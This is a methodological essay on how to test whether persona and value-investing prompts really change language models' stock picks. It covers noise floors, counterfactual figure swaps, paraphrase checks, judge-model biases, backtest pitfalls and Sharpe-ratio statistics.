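Counting how many picks changed doesn't show whether they changed in the intended direction. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models traded Apple or Tesla shares for 102 trading days with the persona of an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. In all 24 comparisons, the decisions models made with a plain persona prompt differed significantly from those they made without a persona.

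The herding persona had its intended effect, with an increase of 32 to 67 percentage points in the share of decisions that followed the latest price move. The loss-averse persona was supposed to make models hold more often after a loss than after a gain. It changed their behaviour, but had no significant effect of this kind in eight tests.

The stock experiment therefore needs outcomes with a direction:

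| Outcome | How to calculate it | If the value stance works |
|---|---|---|
| Shared picks | Companies that appear on both of two lists | Falls below the noise floor |
| Size | Median market-capitalisation percentile of the 20 picks | May or may not fall |
| Cheapness | Median earnings-yield percentile of the 20 picks | Rises |
| Attention | Median percentile for news articles, among companies of similar size | Probably falls |
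| Reasons | Share of statements in the explanations that rest on cash flow and price | Rises |

A percentile gives a company's position in the table, so a company at the 90th percentile for size is larger than 90% of the 200 companies. Suppose the neutral picks have a median size percentile of 88 and a median earnings-yield percentile of 40. If the value stance changes these to 65 and 41, the model has moved away from large companies but not toward cheap ones. A change to 87 and 70 would be much better evidence of value investing, even though the companies are about as large as before.

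The experimenter should measure media attention separately, because Zhi and colleagues concluded that models favoured companies with more media exposure over those with sound fundamentals. Large companies get more coverage just by being large, so the experimenter compares each pick with companies of similar size. A prompt can also lead a model to pick smaller companies that still get heavy coverage, for example if it replaces Apple with a small meme stock.

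A statement in an explanation counts only if it gives a figure that matches the table. "It costs nine times last year's free cash flow" counts if the figure is right, while "it has an attractive valuation" does not. Code can check the figures, and people who don't know which prompt produced each explanation can check a sample of the rest.

Earnings yield is only a rough guide to intrinsic value, and it is a poor test of the criteria prompt if the criteria mention it. A model told to choose stocks with high earnings yields will choose them, which shows little more than that it followed the instruction. A fairer test of that prompt would use a measure the criteria leave out, such as free cash flow relative to price.

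### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose that a neutral prompt and a value prompt each produce a list of 20, and that the lists share 13 companies. The *Jaccard index* expresses this overlap as the number of companies on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each list has seven companies of its own, so the index is

13 / (13 + 7 + 7) = 13/27 = 0.48

| Shared picks out of 20 | Jaccard index |
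|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.05 |

The last row is what chance would give, since two random lists of 20 from 200 companies share two on average.

If two runs of the same prompt share only 16 picks, four picks change even when the prompt stays the same. The value prompt then accounts for about three of the seven picks that changed. Shared picks suit this subtraction better than the index, because the index doesn't fall by the same amount with each change. The first four changes lower it by 0.33 and the next three by 0.19.

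The noise floor should be calculated from repeats of both prompts, because one may give more consistent answers than the other. If repeats of the neutral prompt share 16 picks and repeats of the value prompt share 14, the floor is their average, 15. The difference in prompts then accounts for about two changed picks.

The meaning of "three changed picks" can be made exact. Let p be the chance that a company appears on the neutral list and q the chance that it appears on the value list. Two independent neutral lists share Σp² companies on average, where Σ means adding up over all 200 companies. Two value lists share Σq², and one of each shares Σpq. Subtracting the last from the average of the first two gives

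(Σp² + Σq²)/2 − Σpq = ½ Σ(p − q)²

The result is zero only if every company has the same chance of appearing on both lists. It is three if the value prompt replaces three certain picks with three other certain picks. It is also three if 12 certain picks drop to a 50% chance and 12 companies that never appeared rise to 50%, even though the value prompt then replaces six neutral picks on average. The subtraction therefore removes noise correctly but undercounts small changes spread over many companies.

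The noise floor can be well below 16 shared companies out of 20. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models score the same 100 US shares three times with identical prompts for each of 48 trading days. They then compared the sets of 20 companies with the ten highest and ten lowest scores. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the average Jaccard index was 0.57 to 0.66, or roughly 14 to 16 shared companies, depending on the information supplied and how much the model reasoned. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it was 0.36 to 0.52, or roughly 10 to 14. No two runs produced identical sets.

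An average of thirteen shared picks, as in Cuccarese's blinding study, could therefore suggest a real effect with one model but be ordinary noise with another.

Models also differ in what they tend to choose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 of 200 ingredients for a story, 30 times each. Each model's lists resembled one another more than chance would produce, and software that compared a list with the others could identify the model behind it 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. An experimenter therefore has to measure the noise floor for each model and task instead of taking it from another study.

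If the model ranks the whole table, the experimenter can report both the correlation between full rankings and the overlap at the top, to show whether a prompt reordered everything or just the first few places. These measures can differ widely. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), nine models each developed a trading strategy that ranked shares, and the most similar pair of rankings had a correlation of 0.94 but only about 39 of their top 75 shares in common. The overlap matters more to an investor, who buys from the top of the list.

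### Swapping two companies' figures

A model can cite a company's cash flow even if the cash flow did not influence its choice. A *counterfactual swap* tests for influence by exchanging two companies' figures while leaving their names in place. For this test, the model ranks a shorter table of 30 companies from best to worst.

Suppose that a famous company ranks 4th and an obscure one 24th, a lead of 20 places. After the swap, the famous company ranks 10th and the obscure one 18th, a lead of eight. Let F be the part of the original lead that comes from the figures and N the part that comes from the names. The swap reverses F and leaves N alone:

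N + F = 20

N − F = 8

So N is 14 and F is 6, which means the names account for 70% of the original lead. If the model had followed only the figures, the obscure company would now lead by 20 places. The calculation assumes that the two parts add up, which is only roughly true of ranks, so the experimenter should average the result over many pairs and runs.

A model may discount the swapped figures because they conflict with what it learned in training. There is some reason to do so if, for example, the table gives a profit for Apple that is very different from the real one. The swap is less obvious when the paired companies are similar in size and from the same industry. The comparison between prompts also matters more than any single result. If N is 14 with the neutral prompt and 5 with the value stance, the stance has made the model rely more on the figures. As a check on the method, N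 should be close to zero with coded names.

Invented companies avoid the problem of memory. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) keeps an invented company's figures fixed and changes only who recommends it. In one case, a "strong buy" rating for Silverline Analytics comes from either a JP Morgan analyst or a retail investor's blog. But an invented company has no reputation, so this method can't show how much a famous company's name matters.

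A simpler test is to double one company's share price and market capitalisation and leave its profit, cash flow and debt unchanged. Its earnings yield halves, so a value investor should like it less. If a model given the value stance produces an answer that praises the company's cash flow but ranks it just as highly at twice the price, the ranking reflects the quality of the business but not its price.

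Neither test requires a correct list of shares. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, used the same principle to study financial advice. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently, then worked out which details predicted the recommended portfolios. In most of the four GPT models they tested, the client's stated tolerance for risk carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income carried little. Ross and Lo could therefore conclude, without knowing the best portfolio for any client, that the models were neglecting information an adviser should use.

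### Why each prompt needs several wordings

"Choose as a value investor would" is only one way to state a value-investing stance, and a result from a single sentence may depend on its exact wording. Each prompt therefore needs several paraphrases, and the effect of the stance should be larger than the differences in results between them.

Wang and colleagues ran this check with two descriptions of each persona. The differences between personas exceeded those between descriptions of the same persona in 15 of 16 comparisons, including all eight that used direct measures of the models' decisions. This is good evidence that personas can have effects beyond those of their specific wording, at least for personas as distinct as overconfidence and loss aversion.

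Other research shows why the check is necessary. When Romanou and colleagues made changes to benchmark questions that preserved their meaning, such as typos or rewording, a single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. For some models, these changes accounted for up to half the variation in whether answers were right. Half is an upper limit, because they ran each version only once and so couldn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise.

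In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the prompt from the variation between runs of the same prompt. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Some versions changed the prompt substantially, such as by adding a creative persona, while others only introduced a few spelling mistakes.

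| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |
| Model and prompt combined | 12% | the rest |

The same prompts had a large effect on one outcome and almost none on another, so a study of value prompts that measured only the explanations, or only the picks, could easily reach the wrong general conclusion.

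Some researchers think prompt sensitivity is overstated. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when the model worded them unexpectedly. This problem matters less for stock picks, because code can match a ticker however the model phrases the rest of its answer. It does affect the scoring of explanations, because two models can express the same reason in different words.

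A well-designed experiment may also find no effect. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed the data from published studies. With a neutral prompt, its conclusions matched the originals in 80% of studies. The figure was 82% when the model was told to expect the claim to hold, and 77% when it was told to be a sceptical reviewer. The paper found no clear evidence that framing mattered. Someone who had compared only the last two prompts might have given the five-point gap more weight.

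### How many wordings and how many runs?

Eight wordings of each prompt, with five runs of each wording, would be a reasonable start. With eight prompts and both name conditions, that makes 640 runs per model. The 40 runs of each prompt with names visible aren't 40 independent pieces of evidence, because runs of the same wording tend to resemble each other. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term *pseudoreplication* for treating such responses as if they came from separate participants.

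The cost of this mistake can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171. The standard correction divides the number of responses by

1 + (responses per prompt − 1) × correlation ≈ 1 + 24.2 × 0.171 ≈ 5.1

So the 8,830 responses carried only about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the paper reports that its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Its main findings held after the correction, but a smaller effect might not have.

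For the stock experiment, the simplest solution is to average the five runs of each wording and then treat the wording as the unit of analysis. Each prompt then contributes eight numbers. Suppose that the median earnings-yield percentile has a standard deviation of 6 points between wordings and 8 points between runs of the same wording. The standard error of a prompt's average is

√(6²/8 + 8²/40) = 2.5 points

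| Design for each prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 wordings, 5 runs each | 40 | 2.5 |
| 8 wordings, 50 runs each | 400 | 2.2 |
| 16 wordings, 5 runs each | 80 | 1.7 |

Doubling the number of wordings helps more than running each one ten times as often, because extra runs of the same wording don't show how a different one would have worked. With the first design, a 10-point difference between two prompts has a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 17.5 points. The stance probably has an effect, but it could be anywhere from trivial to large, which readers couldn't tell from the 10-point figure alone.

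### Testing whether the difference is real

A *permutation test* suits this design because it makes few assumptions about how the results vary. The experimenter has eight averages from the value stance and eight from the filler. If the stance had no effect, the labels "value" and "filler" would be arbitrary, and each of the 12,870 ways to split the 16 averages into two groups of eight would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one.

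The number of wordings limits how small that p-value can be. With three per prompt, there are 20 ways to split the six wordings into two equal groups. Two of these, the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped, always give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value can't go below 2/20, or 10%. With five per prompt the minimum is 2/252, or about 0.8%, and with eight it is about 0.016%.

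Such small p-values matter because the experiment involves many tests. Seven comparisons on each of five outcomes make 35, not counting the versions with hidden names. If no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would be 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83%.

The Holm method, which Chen and Wang used, corrects for this. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 5% divided by the number of tests, here 35, which gives 0.14%. The next must be below 5% divided by 34, and so on until one fails. With five wordings per prompt, no result could pass the first step. Wang and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of trying to prevent every one.

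It also helps to choose one main question in advance, which here is whether the value stance raises the median earnings-yield percentile compared with filler when names are visible. The experimenter can *preregister* the study by publishing this question, all the wordings, and the planned analysis before the first run. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that this matters especially for language models, because trying another prompt is so easy. A researcher can test dozens of value prompts and report only the one that worked, without intending to mislead anyone. The paper also notes that preregistration is still rare in this field.

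The plan should also cover answers that break the rules, such as a list of 19 companies or one with a company from outside the table. Chen and Wang kept failed responses in their main analysis and gave them a neutral score. Dropping them could bias the comparison, because a complicated prompt may cause more failures than a simple one. They also decided beforehand how large an improvement would be worth having. In the stock experiment, a rise of two percentile points could be real but too small to matter to an investor.

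### Value vocabulary without different picks

Readers are most likely to misread the experiment by looking at the explanations and neglecting the picks. A model given the value stance may write about margins of safety and patient ownership but recommend the same companies as before. *ActTraitBench* (2026) similarly found that when a prompt assigned a personality trait, models' descriptions of themselves generally matched it more closely than their decisions did. Kong and colleagues use the term "narrative bias" for a convincing story that the evidence doesn't support, and recommend treating a model's explanations as claims to be tested.

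In the stock experiment, this failure would show up as a rise in the share of statements about cash flow and price, while the overlap with the neutral picks stayed at the noise floor and the earnings-yield percentile didn't change.

Very stable picks can also be misleading. With the overconfident persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla on every one of the 102 days, in all five runs with the plain prompt. These picks were easy to tell apart from those of other personas, but they didn't respond to the news or the price. A Buffett prompt that always returned Berkshire's best-known holdings would look equally consistent. Doubling those companies' share prices in the input would show whether the figures affected the choice.

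### Model judges that reward the wrong things

Researchers often have another language model grade the answers, since reading hundreds of explanations takes time. But according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), model judges have a known bias toward a confident, authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong. A persona changes the style of an answer, so a judge could rate the Buffett prompt's analysis more highly just because it sounds like an expert's.

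Formatting has a similar effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57% of the time. The order of the answers, which is well known to have biased earlier judges, made almost no difference.

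A judge's scores also depend on what it is told about an answer's origin. Chae and colleagues had models grade selections on a seven-point scale, labeling each as the model's own or another model's. The label "your own selection" raised average scores by about 0.4 points compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true. A judge in the stock experiment should therefore see neither the prompt nor the name of the model that wrote the explanation.

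A judge model's ratings also depend on how its own instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same judge was run again with identical instructions at a temperature near zero, but it averaged only 0.40 when the instructions were paraphrased. Human annotators given the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80. At a temperature of 0.7, identical instructions produced a kappa of only 0.39, so some judges are unreliable even when their instructions stay the same.

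How consistently judges rate answers depends heavily on the type of question. Kappa across paraphrases averaged 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, but 0.28 when they rated the general quality of open-ended replies. "Does this sentence give a figure from the table?" is therefore a much better question for a judge than "How good is this value analysis?" Averaging over several wordings of the judge's instructions also made the results more stable. The experiment doesn't need a judge for its main outcomes, because code can count the picks and calculate their percentiles.

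### When the model changes

A result applies to the model version that produced it. Ross and Lo found that web search had opposite effects on an older and a newer model from the same company. Two judges compared investment explanations written with and without web search, and found the version with web search deeper in only 23% of cases for GPT-4o, but in 83% of cases for GPT-5.4.

Providers can also update a model without changing its name. If the experimenter runs all the neutral prompts on Monday and all the value prompts on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the stance. Running the prompts in random order spreads the effect of any update across both kinds of prompt. The report should give the dates of the runs and, if the provider supplies it, the exact model version.

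After a model update, the experimenter can rerun only the filler and value prompts on the same table. Both need repeating because the update may have changed the default answer as well as the response to the value stance. If the new model already chooses cheaper shares by default, the value stance may change its picks less than before, even though the picks made under that stance are no worse.

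## Do investment returns show that a stance worked?

Investment returns usually don't show that a stance worked, at least within a few years, because they depend on luck and on which kinds of shares rose as well as on the model's analysis. Whether a prompt changed the analysis as intended is a separate question, which the experiment with 200 companies could answer in days without any returns.

A sound value analysis can be followed by poor returns for a long time. The company in the earlier example had an estimated value of $62.50 a share and a price of $45. Closing that gap adds about 12% a year to the buyer's return if it takes three years, but only 3.3% a year if it takes ten. The analysis is equally good in both cases. Meanwhile, popular shares can keep rising because investors become willing to pay more for them.

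The same preference can also help in one year and hurt in another. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large US shares in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, with a prompt that suggested no investment style. Leaning away from growth shares saved the models money in 2022, when the Nasdaq-100 fell by about a third. In 2020, the models that leaned toward growth made the most. Someone who tested a value stance only in 2022 could easily have credited good analysis for returns that came from a good year for value shares.

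### How long a portfolio has to run

Investors often judge a portfolio by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns (its volatility). The GuruAgents figures for the Buffett persona give a ratio of about 1.4 over 21 months, without subtracting the safe rate.

If daily returns are independent and annual volatility is σ, the average annual return over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides that average by σ, so its own standard error is about 1/√T. Twenty-one months is 1.75 years, which gives

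1/√1.75 = 0.76

The 95% interval around 1.4 therefore runs from about −0.1 to 2.9, which includes zero. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) derives versions of this approximation for other conditions, including returns that depend on earlier returns.

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd warn in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* against reading a p-value as the probability that a strategy works. Suppose that ten of every 100 value prompts improve returns, and that a test at the 5% level detects half of those. Five good prompts would pass, along with about 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so a prompt that passes has only about a 53% chance of being good.

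Comparing two portfolios over the same days is more precise, because both respond to much of the same market news. The experimenter subtracts one portfolio's return from the other's each day and analyses the differences. If each portfolio has a volatility of 18%, the volatility of the difference is

18% × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

Suppose that a value prompt truly earns 3 percentage points a year more than a neutral one:

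| Correlation between portfolios | Volatility of the difference | Standard error over 21 months | Years until 3 points equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 19.2 points | 288 |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 6.1 points | 29 |
| 0.98 | 3.6% | 2.7 points | 6 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the better portfolio would still be behind after five years about one time in five. With a correlation of 0.98, a 3-point advantage would become clear sooner, but it is also less likely, because the two portfolios probably hold much the same shares.

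A difference in average returns can mislead if one portfolio takes more risk. *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2008) shows how to compare the two portfolios' Sharpe ratios instead. The method repeatedly resamples blocks of consecutive dates, keeping both portfolios' returns for each date together. This preserves the relationship between the portfolios' returns and the tendency of volatile days to cluster. A popular older test ignored this clustering.

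### What goes wrong in a backtest

Waiting 29 years is impractical, so researchers run *backtests*, which simulate trading in the past. These provide more data but introduce their own errors. Kong and colleagues found that none of five common biases was discussed in more than 28% of the papers they reviewed. They argue that a backtest that uses future information or omits companies can't support a claim about real trading, however good its returns.

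*Look-ahead bias* means using information that nobody had at the time of the trade. A language model can do this from memory, because its training text may describe what happened next. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading systems on GPT-4o over two half-years, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it covered only the first. In the second period, the systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

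Memory is a plausible cause of the five systems' declines. GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market events, depending on the type of question. But a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five systems shared a model and a market, so their declines aren't independent results.

*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between models trained only on text from before each date and similar models that had also seen later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio of a news-based strategy from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third model, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain.

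Memorising past share moves doesn't always help a model trade. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. But giving it company names and dates didn't improve its forecasts. Some forecasting ability also remains after the cutoff. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model's interpretation of company transcripts still predicted investment spending after the cutoff, while the part of the signal linked to memorised outcomes disappeared.

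It therefore makes sense to test models only on data from after their training cutoff, but the stated cutoff may be inexact. Kong and colleagues cite models that knew about events after their stated cutoffs, while *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the stated date. Web search can also give a model later information, because pages change after publication and search engines rank them by the attention they later received.

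The time of day a headline is published can also change a backtest's result. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to closing prices by date. It lost 0.07% when the backtest used each headline only after its publication and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from headlines published after the market had closed.

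Leaving out companies that did badly can also inflate returns, an error called *survivorship bias*. Wang's list contains 56 companies that are large today. Equal investments in all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but nobody could have known in January 2020 which companies would be on the list. The error may be especially large for a value stance, since failing companies often look cheap. If 18 cheap shares each gain 15% and two become worthless, the average return is 3.5%, but it rises to 15% if the two failures are left out.

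Trying many prompts and reporting the best also produces impressive results by chance. Suppose that every prompt has a true Sharpe ratio of zero and that each runs for 21 months:

| Useless prompts tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1.90 |

The best of 20 useless prompts would typically score about 1.4. These figures assume independent results, and prompts that choose similar shares would inflate the best score less. *Deflating the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, 2014) corrects for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The correction requires a full count of the strategies tried, which researchers don't always keep.

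Apparent effects of prompts on returns have already proved unreliable. In a pilot study by Wang, adding four risk rules to the prompt raised returns by an average of 7.3 percentage points and helped in eight of nine comparisons. In a retest with one of the three models and more runs, the same rules lowered returns by an average of 7.5 points. Neither average was clearly different from zero. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of live trading, calls its best prompt result provisional because its authors had previously retracted similar claims.

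Costs can erase any remaining advantage. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines slightly predicted the next day's returns, but following them meant replacing 82% of the top-ranked shares every day. Wang calculates that a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would erase the gain. A value portfolio should require far less trading, but Kong and colleagues also count the cost of running the model. For someone with $10,000 invested, $100 a year in model fees reduces the annual return by one percentage point.

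### Scoring recommendations one at a time

A short trading record gives one portfolio return but may contain hundreds of recommendations, and scoring each one seems to provide much more evidence. Zhang scores daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek against each share's return over about the next month.

The number of calls greatly overstates the amount of evidence. Claude's 930 scored calls fell on 160 dates, and the months of returns used to score calls from consecutive days mostly overlap. Those dates contain only about eight separate 20-day periods. Adding other models hardly helps, because the three models made nearly the same errors. With their error correlation of 0.96, even a thousand models would provide only as much evidence as 1/0.96, or 1.04, independent models.

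When nearly all of a model's calls are "buy", its accuracy also depends on how many shares rise. In calm markets, 53.2% of the shares rose over the following month and Claude's calls were right 48.1% of the time. After market falls, 61.9% rose and its calls were right 62.8% of the time. Accuracy improved by almost 15 percentage points, mostly because more shares went up.

Scoring calls can even give a different verdict from scoring the portfolio they produce. Zhang tested a policy that bought shares on a combined signal from the three models and sold them when DeepSeek said "sell". *Alpha* here is the return left over after subtracting the part that the policy's beta, its sensitivity to the market, explains:

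| | Each call scored separately | Portfolio that the trades imply |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| Alpha | 4.9% per 20 days | 51% a year |
| 95% interval for alpha | −0.8% to 6.1% | 1% to 100% |

The portfolio's beta was well above 1. Scoring the policy by its calls gives a beta below 1, which makes it look cautious, because this method counts a "sell" as a gain whenever the share falls, as if the investor had bet against it. In a falling market, those apparent gains offset the losses on "buy" calls. But an investor who sells a share only stops owning it, and the shares that remain can still fall sharply.

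The methods also weight results differently. Call scoring weights every recommendation equally, while the portfolio's alpha weights every day equally, however much money is invested. Suppose a portfolio gains 10% on a day when it holds $1,000 and loses 5% on a day when it holds $100,000. Its average daily return is 2.5%, but it has lost $4,900. Similarly, a portfolio in Zhang's data that followed the combined buying signal and never sold lost $2.37 million, even though it also had an alpha of 51% a year. The policy with DeepSeek's sell calls made $4.99 million, but it also sized its positions differently, so the sell calls can't explain the whole gap.

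Nearly all of the policy's profit came from two chipmakers, Micron and AMD. Without them, its alpha was −8% a year. Zhang then kept the dates and amounts of every purchase but replaced the companies with random ones from the same list. These random portfolios had a median alpha of 12% a year, so the list itself did well. Only 1% matched the policy's alpha over the whole period, but 28% matched it on purchases made after Zhang had settled the rules. The later test covers only 22 purchases, too few to rule out some skill.

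### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the experimenter first fixes the prompts, the model version and the trading rules. The model then makes recommendations in real time, and the experimenter records them before anyone knows the results. The model should choose from the list of shares available on each date. The experimenter also needs to run each prompt several times, because two runs of the same model in Wang's study ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

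The main comparison is with a portfolio from a neutral prompt, using the same model, data and trading dates. Both portfolios should also keep the same proportion of their money in stocks. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model cautious will appear to work better in a falling market because the portfolio holds more cash. In Wang's follow-up, a single rule to hold 30% cash when markets looked risky cut the proportion invested by 30.3 percentage points and the largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. None of the rules in the follow-up improved the choice of stocks.

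The other essential benchmark is a mechanical value screen, which is code that ranks the same companies by earnings yield and buys the cheapest 20 without a language model. Suppose the neutral portfolio earns 8% a year, the screen 11% and the value prompt 11.5%. The value prompt earns 3.5 points more than the neutral portfolio, but the screen alone earns 3 points more. Simple rules can be hard to beat in practice. In 2020 and 2026, a rule that followed price trends made more money than any of Wang's models, without making a forecast.

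The experimenter should also work out how much of the difference comes from exposure to particular kinds of shares. For each day, a regression can estimate

value return − neutral return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value + b₄ × sector + error

Each factor is the return on one kind of share relative to another, such as small companies relative to large ones. A full version of the analysis also has a separate term for each sector. Wang's similar analysis used market, size, growth and momentum factors, and exposure to them accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but a typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 points a year, so it would have had to be about 14 points to be significant.

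Adjusting returns for value removes part of what a value stance is supposed to add, so studies should report results both with and without the adjustment. If the value prompt beats the neutral one only before the adjustment, its advantage came from buying cheap shares when cheap shares did well. An advantage that remains after the adjustment is better evidence that the model chose well among cheap shares.

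A portfolio's exposures can be estimated precisely much sooner than its alpha. With 21 months of daily returns, market volatility of 16% and unexplained volatility of 8%, the standard error is about 0.02 for market beta and 6 percentage points a year for alpha. An investor could therefore learn fairly quickly that a prompt had changed the kind of shares a model buys, but could still be unsure years later whether the model had picked them well.
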